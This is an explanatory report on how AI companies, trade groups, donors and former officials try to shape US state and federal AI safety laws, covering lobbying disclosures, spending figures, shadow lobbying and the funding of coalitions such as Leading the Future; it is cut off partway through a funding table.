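# How industry-funded coalitions and former officials shape the politics of AI safety regulation

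## AI safety rules and the ways companies try to influence them

An AI safety rule is a law or regulation that requires developers of advanced AI to assess, disclose or reduce serious risks from their models. California enacted the first American one in September 2025, New York and Illinois followed within a year, and Congress has yet to pass any. The companies bound by these rules have tried to shape them from the start, as have investors and trade associations, sometimes with the help of former officials. Their money and effort have gone into both blocking the rules and getting them passed.

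### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The law covers only "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on the very few developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

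Those companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they decide that a model is dangerous, what they do about it, and how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law sets no standard for how safe is safe enough. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislative staff called this a "very light-touch approach" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

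Developers must also report safety incidents. California gives them 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Its law takes effect in January 2027 and the first audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and does not assess the framework's quality.

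Developers who break these duties face fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. Whether people harmed by a model can sue its developer is a separate dispute. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to shield developers from lawsuits, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports, and the tech industry praised the plan.

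### Who writes them, and the main contests

In the United States, the states have written all the binding rules so far. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the template that the three state laws share. The laws reach far beyond state lines because the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to lawmakers cited by the Springfield Business Journal. Congress could override them through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Federal agencies matter less for now, and federal reviews of new frontier models remain voluntary. The leading House proposals of 2026 would put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing auditors and receiving incident reports. The June draft would assign this work to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the July bill that followed would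 assign it to a new under secretary.

The European Union has a single law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission proposed and the European Parliament and member governments adopted. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. It also sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

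The main contests, in order:

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the first attempt at a frontier safety law, and convened experts to advise on a new one.
- July 2025: the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower successor to SB 1047.
- November 2025: the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and the delay has since become law.
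- December 2025: President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which a later amendment brought close to California's law.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a House draft that joined audits and incident reports to three years of preemption.
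- July 2026: Illinois enacted SB 315, with its audit duty.

The push for a moratorium continued after the Senate vote, and by that November Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The narrower June 2026 draft would have displaced only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but that still included all three state safety laws.

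Obernolte and Trahan then turned the draft's safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or release on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). No state law contains this power. As introduced in July, the bill barred states from imposing their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive. The bill now goes to a House that Democrats will control from January 2027. The president may still veto anything stricter than the White House wants, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a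 Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

### Who wants what

It is tempting to write "the AI industry opposes regulation" and move on. The public positions don't support that.

The large internet platforms speak mostly through groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, and they ask for one national rule in place of many state ones. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The groups don't necessarily want the national rule to be strict. NetChoice liked the June draft in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing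 regime", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

AI labs have disagreed with the tech platforms' trade groups more than once. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, while CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, records that OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing Illinois's SB 315, which NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the federal government was well placed to lead, but that three states with matching laws could in effect set a national direction.

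Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants Congress to preempt state AI laws. *The AI factions*, a guide to the money in AI politics, reports this figure (Gage, 2026). A company can therefore endorse a state law while its president funds a campaign to override such laws, and anyone tracing influence has to record both.

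Leading the Future's other large donors are the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz. According to Gage, the network believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should replace state laws. Chip makers have a narrower interest. Nvidia has disagreed with Washington mainly over export controls, which limit the chips it may sell to China and are not safety rules in the sense used here. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sided with the platforms on state laws in December 2025, warning that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

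Safety groups want binding duties for frontier developers, but in 2026 they have mostly fought federal preemption of state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI favoured the independent audits in the draft bipartisan bill but opposed its preemption clause. Among consumer and watchdog groups, Public Citizen doubted that the government would have the staff to enforce the bill, and the Tech Oversight Project complained that it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no". These reactions come from the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) and Roll Call. Opposition to preemption also crosses party lines. Chip Roy, a very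 conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter".

Safety groups can also have industry funding. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and speaks for Public First, a political network whose non-profit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's money nor Andreessen's makes the arguments on either side wrong, but the questions a reader would ask CCIA about its members also apply to Carson's organisations.

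### The channels

The simplest way for companies to influence the rules is direct lobbying, in which their staff or hired lobbyists ask officials for something. In May 2026, for example, CCIA wrote to Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, asking him to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists and their employers to file reports called lobbying disclosures.

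A coalition is an organisation that speaks for several companies or donors on policy. It may be a trade association, an advocacy group or a political committee. Some are 501(c)(4)s, non-profits that may campaign on policy, and within limits on elections, without publishing their donors. Dark money is political spending whose original donors stay hidden.

When people move between government posts and the companies that government decisions affect, they take their knowledge and contacts with them. This movement, in either direction, is called the revolving door. A cooling-off period is a time after leaving office when a former official may not lobby or contact former colleagues for a client.

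Public argument covers testimony, advertising, opinion articles and commissioned numbers such as CCIA's $600 billion. The most common argument in AI policy is the competitiveness argument, that a safety rule would weaken domestic companies against rivals, usually Chinese ones. People who write safety rules now use its vocabulary too. When Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, she promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

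Election spending runs largely through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, in which case the original source of the money may stay undisclosed. By Gage's count, pro-safety committees outspent those on the other side in the 2026 midterms.

Companies can also sue. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's AI Act, which covers more than safety. The state replaced the law with a weaker version in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

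### When influence becomes capture

Supporters and opponents of new AI safety rules both warn of capture. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he described many in Washington as "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Opponents warn that the rules themselves are captured.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The textbook case is a licensing rule that keeps newcomers out. The few companies that gain from such a rule have good reason to organise, while the many people who pay for it each lose too little to organise against it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this to technology and expects the largest companies to shape the rules that lawmakers aim at them. On this view, a company that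 asks for regulation deserves more suspicion than one that resists it, and Anthropic is the obvious example. The state laws fit the theory badly in one respect, because their heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue and therefore apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals, not to start-ups. They could still discourage a company that is growing towards the threshold.

Stigler's claim comes close to treating all regulation as captured, so it is too sweeping to serve as a test. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), political scientist Daniel Carpenter and economic policy historian David Moss define capture more strictly, as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest. The definition covers rules that an industry weakens as well as rules that it acquires.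 Carpenter calls the weakening of rules "corrosive" capture, and most complaints about AI lobbying are of this kind. He and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should.

Before calling something capture, an accuser has to show three things:

1. A public interest. The accuser must say what the rule ought to achieve for the public, in terms that an opponent could dispute with evidence.
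2. The industry's intent and action. Companies must have wanted the change and done something that could plausibly have brought it about.
3. A shift in policy. The rule, or its enforcement, must have moved away from that public interest and towards the industry's.

Capture can be entirely lawful. Lobbying is legal, and in the United States the Constitution protects it. Lobbying becomes capture only when it moves policy away from the public interest, which is the third element of the definition. If a company persuades a legislator to remove a clause that really is unworkable, the change serves both the public and the company, so it is not capture, however hard the company lobbied.

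Most accusations of industry influence lack at least one element, such as a policy shift or evidence that companies caused it. Companies were very active on Connecticut's law, but the governor signed it, so there was no shift. In Utah, a frontier AI bill died in the state Senate in 2026 after a letter from the White House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That was a shift, but the White House is the only known actor, and an accuser would still need evidence of what companies did to prompt the letter.

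Audit requirements are a hard case because people disagree about whether dropping them hurt the public interest. California's legislature cut an audit requirement from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, and New York's RAISE Act lost one after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In both states, industry fairly clearly acted and the bill changed. The trade groups argued in Illinois that nobody had yet certified auditors, settled on methods or agreed on safety standards. The NYU center calls this argument weak because the Illinois audits start only in 2028 and check only whether a company keeps its own promises. But it also concedes that several labs' published promises are too vague to audit meaningfully, which partly supports the trade groups. If the first Illinois audits prove workable, the case that California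 and New York gave up something valuable will be much stronger.

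## Reading lobbying disclosures

Companies that lobby in Washington have to report it, and anyone can search the reports online for free. This makes the reports the easiest way to find evidence that a company tried to influence a rule. They show who lobbied, for whom, on what broad subjects and at roughly what total cost. They rarely show what a company asked for, and almost never how much it spent on one bill.

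### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist narrowly. According to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, a person is a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays them, they contact covered officials more than once, and they spend at least 20% of their time working for that client on lobbying over any three months. Research and preparation count towards the 20% if the person intends to use them in such contacts.

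The covered officials are members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, the staff of the president's executive office, political appointees in the agencies, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants aren't covered, so an AI company's engineers can talk to career scientists at the Commerce Department all year without making a lobbying contact. State officials aren't covered either, so nobody has to list the campaigns over California's SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315 in a federal report.

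The Act also sets dollar thresholds for registration. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. In January 2025, these figures rose from $14,000 and $3,000, and they are adjusted for inflation every four years (Inside Political Law, 2025). For companies that spend a million dollars a quarter, the thresholds matter much less than the 20% test and the contact test, which determine which people the company has to name. In one of the official examples, an employee spends a quarter of her time on an issue and contacts her congressman once, in June. Her company has to register only when she follows up in August.

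A lobbying coalition files disclosures in its own name. It has to name only the members or donors that give more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and also take an active part in planning or directing it. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House treat paying dues or "merely donating" as passive. So a company can fund most of a coalition's lobbying without being named in the filing if it leaves the strategy to the coalition's staff.

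The Secretary and the Clerk check the filings for accuracy and completeness, but they can't enforce the law. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia does that.

### Inside a quarterly report

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, which Anthony Cimino signed on July 20, is a convenient example to walk through.

A company reports one figure for all its lobbying expenses, and a lobbying firm reports one figure for its income from the client. Both are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The form has no box for dividing the total by subject. A company's total must include what it paid outside lobbying firms, so many people count that money twice when they add the firms' reported income to it.

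The form then has a page for each "general issue area", which filers pick from a fixed list of codes. None is for AI. Anthropic used seven: computers, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour. Each page has a free-text field for specific issues. On the computer page, Anthropic entered nine broad topics, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight", and then sixteen named bills, budgets and rules. Most of the named items concern export controls, military AI, children's safety or jobs. The science page repeats the whole list, with the same seven lobbyists, so anyone who counts entries will count much of the same work twice.

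Anthropic reported lobbying the House, the Senate, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It did not name the Pentagon, although it listed the Pentagon's purchasing rules as a topic and the two were in open dispute over how the military may use Anthropic's models. Anthropic may have taken the dispute to Congress and the White House instead, or its talks with the Pentagon may have fallen under an exception, such as the one for communications that an existing contract requires, but the form doesn't show which.

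Each page of a company's report ends with the names of its own lobbyists and a column for any senior government posts they previously held. Outside lobbyists appear only on their own firms' reports. A reader can therefore find the company's lobbying spending in its own report, but needs the outside firms' reports as well to identify everyone who lobbied for it.

The Act requires filers to list the bills they lobbied on, but not to say whether they supported or opposed them. A company trying to block a bill can describe its work in the same words as a company trying to pass it. Anthropic's entry for the GUARD Act, for example, is "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". A few filers volunteer a position, such as a lobbyist whose report describes lobbying against draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws. For the rest, readers have to find the position in another public source,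 such as a letter, testimony or an endorsement.

Omissions are also hard to interpret. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on audits and preemption in June 2026, during the period this filing covers, and Anthropic didn't name it. But Anthropic did list "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which is broad enough to cover the draft and almost any other AI policy issue. The filing alone doesn't show how much of Anthropic's lobbying effort went into AI safety rules.

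Lobbyists and their employers also file a twice-yearly report listing their federal campaign contributions, gifts to presidential libraries and payments for events that honour officials.

### How many people lobby on AI

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, has the most thorough count of AI lobbyists so far. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House's lobbying filings from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres, variants of these terms, and a few related terms such as "large language model". They counted a lobbyist as an AI lobbyist for a given year if the lobbyist's filings that year contained at least one match. About 90% of the lobbyists they counted for 2025 had filings that mentioned AI itself.

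| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists | Lobbyist–client pairings | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 1,669 | 315 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 1,617 | 283 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 1,672 | 304 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 3,555 | 594 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 4,792 | 821 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 6,110 | 1,024 |

The research group OpenSecrets counted 13,699 lobbyists in total for 2025. The pairings column counts a lobbyist once for each AI client. Of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, companies and corporate trade groups accounted for 5,016, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

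A keyword search misses filers who describe the work in other words. Some write "energy infrastructure" when they mean data centres, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. The search also misses everyone who doesn't register, and some influence that doesn't legally count as lobbying. Data centre companies, for instance, now put much of their effort into the consultations that set rules for the electricity grid.

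The overcounting is probably worse, at least for someone interested in AI safety rules. A lobbyist for a medical-device maker who mentions AI once in December counts as much as one who works on preemption every day. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge this, describing AI as "at least some part" of these people's work. Some of the growth may also reflect a change in vocabulary. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, "Every client has AI embedded now."

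Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge of lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their numbers can't support that conclusion, because a headcount doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for. The corporate 82% also includes companies on opposite sides, among them Anthropic and record companies that want tougher copyright rules for AI developers. The share does support the narrower claim that a congressional office hears about AI from far more corporate lobbyists than other lobbyists.

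Counts for single companies have the same weakness, because they cover lobbying on every subject, including taxes, trade and children's safety online. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 in the second quarter (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). Meta had 86 of the 324, whereas Tanglis and O'Grady found 55 Meta lobbyists who mentioned AI at any time in 2025.

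### What the companies spent

The table shows lobbying on all subjects in the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Company | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.2 |

Most of the first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The more exact figure for Anthropic comes from Legilist, which mirrors the official data, and the one for OpenAI comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. The second-quarter figures for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Issue One, and those for Amazon and Google come from press tallies of the same filings. Nvidia spent $1.25 million that quarter, and Microsoft spent about $3 million. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports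 that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large tech company.

The growth in lobbying spending is at the AI labs. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's third-quarter spending, by contrast, was almost the same as the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

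A rise like that may partly reflect a fight over regulation, but higher lobbying spending doesn't show that a company opposes AI safety rules. Axios found that Anthropic's first-quarter topics included military procurement and supply-chain risk, the central issues in its dispute with the Pentagon, while OpenAI's were copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. Anthropic, which has backed state safety laws, also outspent OpenAI.

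Federal totals can also make a group look less active than it is. NetChoice, the trade association that fought Illinois's audit law, spent $60,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter, compared with TechNet's $440,000. Ranking opponents of state safety laws by their reported federal spending would put NetChoice near the bottom.

A few traps come up again and again:

- Amended reports. Anthropic first put its spending for the second quarter of 2025 at $910,000 and then corrected it to $920,000. Legilist lists both versions. Adding every line for 2025 gives $4.04 million, but the right total is $3.13 million.
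- Corporate families. Issue One puts Alphabet at $5.3 million for the second quarter of 2026, while other tallies have Google at $3.57 million. The likeliest reason is that other Alphabet companies, such as the self-driving firm Waymo, file separately.
- Wrong periods. Issue One's own subheading has 11 companies and their trade associations spending $41.8 million between April and June. The text gives January to June, and the text must be right, since $230,000 a day comes to about $42 million only over six months. The group's earlier analysis, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), had already put the first quarter at $20 million.

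The most quoted figure for total AI lobbying comes from Bloomberg Government, which counted almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Its analysts searched filings for keywords and added up the income that outside lobbying firms reported on every filing that matched. Firms don't have to divide their income by issue, so the analysts counted the whole fee each time. If a hospital chain pays a firm $60,000 to lobby on Medicare rates and taxes, and the firm's report also has one line about AI in diagnosis, all $60,000 goes into the AI total. The keywords also cover more than AI, with terms such as "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses".

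The $130 million is also missing a large amount, because the analysts left out the reports that companies file themselves, which cover the cost of in-house lobbyists. Nobody knows how far this omission offsets the overcount. The figure is a fair measure of what outside firms earned from clients who mentioned AI or something close to it, but it is a poor estimate of spending on AI policy and almost useless for estimating spending on AI safety rules.

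Bloomberg Government's method works better for following one client over time. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm whose founders help fund Leading the Future, paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024. The Recording Industry Association of America paid a similar amount, partly to oppose weaker copyright protection.

### When two totals disagree

In October 2026, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) published *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Schwellenbach, 2026), which found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, up 22% from the previous quarter. A later version of the article puts the increase at 23%. Either percentage implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter.

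In their own second-quarter reports, Anthropic reported $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. The total is $4.42 million, about $1.7 million less than POGO's figures imply.

Schwellenbach worked from a "review of new disclosures", which could include reports from the lobbying firms these companies hire as well as the companies' own. If POGO added the two kinds together, it counted the outside firms' fees twice. For example, a company that spends $1 million on its own staff and pays a lobbying firm $200,000 should report $1.2 million, and the firm will separately report $200,000 of income. Adding the two reports gives $1.4 million, which is $200,000 more than the company spent.

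Legis1, a lobbying-data site, describes Anthropic's $1.01 million for the third quarter of 2025 as "in-house" spending, which could lead readers to add outside fees by mistake. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million for that quarter and $1.1 million for the fourth, while Anthropic's own reports give $1.01 million and $840,000. The differences, $170,000 and $260,000, are about what one would expect from a few outside contracts.

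At 2025 rates, outside fees probably can't explain all of POGO's $1.7 million. Bloomberg Government found that Nvidia's AI-related payments to outside firms in 2025 were close to the recording industry's, which were a little over $1 million, or roughly $250,000 a quarter. Three companies at that rate would account for about $750,000, so the fees would have had to more than double by the spring of 2026 to explain the full amount. That could have happened, since Anthropic's total more than doubled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. So double counting is the best explanation available, but it remains a guess until someone checks each filing.

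A reader can check this by adding the expense figures from the three companies' own third-quarter reports and listing the outside firms' filings separately. Comparing POGO's $7.5 million with the companies' $4.4 million would be a mistake, because it would make a 22% rise look like 70%. POGO's percentage is safer to use than its dollar total, provided POGO counted both quarters the same way.

### Lobbying that nobody registers

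Some people earn money by influencing policy without registering as lobbyists. Critics call this shadow lobbying, and much of it is legal. An adviser can plan a campaign, choose its targets and draft its arguments while a colleague makes the calls. Someone who makes calls can keep them under 20% of the time they work for the client. Bloomberg Government reports that the defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its AI messaging, but the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the public can't see the fees.

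The same rules keep most chief executives off the forms, because they don't meet the legal definition of a lobbyist if they spend less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying. In June 2026, after President Trump signed an order on voluntary testing of new models, OpenAI confirmed that Sam Altman would meet administration officials and members of both parties in Congress, according to the Revolving Door Project. Meetings like these may have more effect than a month of ordinary lobbying.

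Shadow lobbying is by nature hard to measure. In *Empirical Research on the Revolving Door*, a report to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Mirko Draca (2015) tried to detect it through the money it brings in. Draca collected the names of former members of Congress and congressional staff who worked at lobbying firms but had never registered as lobbyists. The number of such staffers rose from about 50 a year before 2008 to more than 120 by the end of 2014. Over the same years, Congress and the Obama administration tightened the rules on registered lobbyists, which gave people a reason not to register.

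Draca then tested whether a firm's lobbying revenue rose when one of these people joined. The model, for 118 firms in half-year periods, was:

ln(revenue) = firm effect + β × (unregistered people) + γ × (registered lobbyists) + period effect + error

The firm effect accounts for whatever stays constant about each firm, such as its size or reputation, so the estimates come from changes within the same firm over time. Because revenue is in logarithms, β and γ are roughly the percentage changes in revenue associated with one more unregistered person and one more registered person, respectively. If unregistered people really spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying, and are otherwise like their registered colleagues, β should be about a fifth of γ.

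Each additional registered former staffer was associated with 7.8% more revenue for a firm, so under the 20% rule the expected figure for an unregistered one would be about 1.6%. Draca found 9.7%, which was not statistically different from the registered figure. An unregistered former member of Congress was associated with an increase of around 20%. Revenue also seemed to jump when such a person arrived rather than rise gradually beforehand, which makes it less likely that the pattern is explained by growing firms hiring more people of every kind.

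Draca reasonably reads this as a strong hint that people aren't keeping to the 20% rule. But the unregistered group may just be better at the job, as Draca acknowledges. A famous former senator's name could also attract clients and raise revenue without the senator lobbying anyone or breaking any rule.

The model's revenue figures also come from firms' disclosures. If this reading is right, Draca detected unregistered lobbyists working on contracts whose fees were public. The method can't detect payments like TurbineOne's, which never appear in a filing. The data also end in 2014, before AI companies had much of a presence in Washington, so the study can't provide a number to add to today's AI totals.

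### The California and EU registers

Since the states have written the binding American rules, much of the lobbying that matters is recorded in state registers, and California's is the obvious one to start with. Companies that employ lobbyists there report every quarter to the Secretary of State. They list payments to their own lobbyists and to each outside firm separately, so a reader can avoid the double counting that muddles the federal totals. They also have to name the bills they lobbied on, but not their position or how much they spent on each bill. The position is usually easy to find, because legislative committees publish analyses that list the organisations for and against each bill.

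The European Union's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments meet. Lobbyists must register to get certain kinds of access, such as a meeting with a commissioner, but they have no general legal duty to register, as they would in the United States. Companies estimate their lobbying costs once a year and report them as a range, so a researcher can't see whether spending rose in the months when the Commission was drafting its delay to the AI Act.

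The EU discloses more about meetings, though. The Commission publishes the date and subject of meetings that commissioners and its senior officials hold with lobbyists, while a US filing lists only the institution contacted, such as the House or the Commerce Department. Researchers can therefore check which companies met which officials before the proposal to delay the AI Act came out in November 2025, but if they are studying the Obernolte–Trahan draft, they can't learn from the federal register whether a company's lobbyists ever met Obernolte or Trahan.

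## Finding out who pays for a coalition

A federal lobbying report gives a coalition's name and its total spending, but it rarely shows who provided the money. To find out, a reader first has to know what kind of legal body the coalition is, because each kind has different disclosure rules. Many coalitions consist of several bodies, such as a super PAC for elections, a non-profit for issue advertising and a limited company that pays the contractors.

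### What each legal form has to publish

| Legal form | Where to look | How soon | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Its own member list; its yearly tax return (Form 990) | List: whenever it likes. Return: about 5 to 11 months after the year ends | What each member pays |
| 501(c)(4) non-profit | Form 990; Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings if it buys election ads | Return: as above. Large election ads: one or two days | Most donors |
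| Super PAC | FEC filings | Donors: monthly or quarterly in an election year. Large ad purchases: one or two days | The people behind a donor that is itself a non-profit or company |
| Limited company | The company register of the state that formed it | Usually within days | Its accounts and, in Delaware, its owners |

Form 990 leaves out donors' names but lists the non-profit's own grants to other organisations. A researcher can therefore search other non-profits' returns for the coalition's name and sometimes find a funder. This search doesn't reveal gifts from companies or rich individuals, which stay unknown unless the donor announces them. Returns can also come late, since a non-profit that spent heavily around the November 2026 midterms can wait until November 2027 to file its return for that year.

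Super PACs disclose sooner, but they report their advertising before they report who paid for it. Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* describes operators who exploit this gap by forming a super PAC shortly before an election. Even an established super PAC could wait until December 2026, a month after the election, to name anyone who gave after October 14.

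In the last weeks of the midterms, several Democratic super PACs reported receiving at least $26 million from a single non-profit that was only weeks old, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). The non-profit didn't have to name its own donors, so voters didn't know whose money it was even though the super PACs had named the non-profit.

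Google and Meta run searchable libraries of the political ads on their own platforms. These are often the first records to appear. They show which group bought an ad but not the group's donors, and they don't cover television, mail or text messages.

### From the donors to an advertisement

Leading the Future, the network that wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, is a useful example because it uses most of these forms. It launched in August 2025 with "more than $100 million in initial funding already committed", according to its press release, which is preserved in Albany CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The release named as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Fortune (2025) reported that the network was "putting $100 million toward"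 friendly politicians. But the release described money that had been pledged, and FEC records show contributions only once they are received.

The first large sums appeared in a filing on January 30, 2026, five months after the launch. Leading the Future had raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to the news site NOTUS. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman had each given $12.5 million, or $50 million in total, so everyone else on the launch list gave the main super PAC at most about $300,000 combined that year. Conway gave $500,000 to one of its affiliates. Lonsdale and Perplexity may have given later, or given to the non-profit arm, which doesn't have to name its donors.

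The main super PAC passes much of its money on. Think Big, an affiliate, targets Democratic voters, and American Mission targets Republicans.

| Period | Sum | What kind of sum |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million | Pledged |
| To December 2025 | $50.3 million, nearly all from four people | Raised |
| To December 2025 | $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI | Transferred |
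| January–March 2026 | $25 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | Raised |
| January–March 2026 | $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission; $3 million to American Mission Florida | Transferred |
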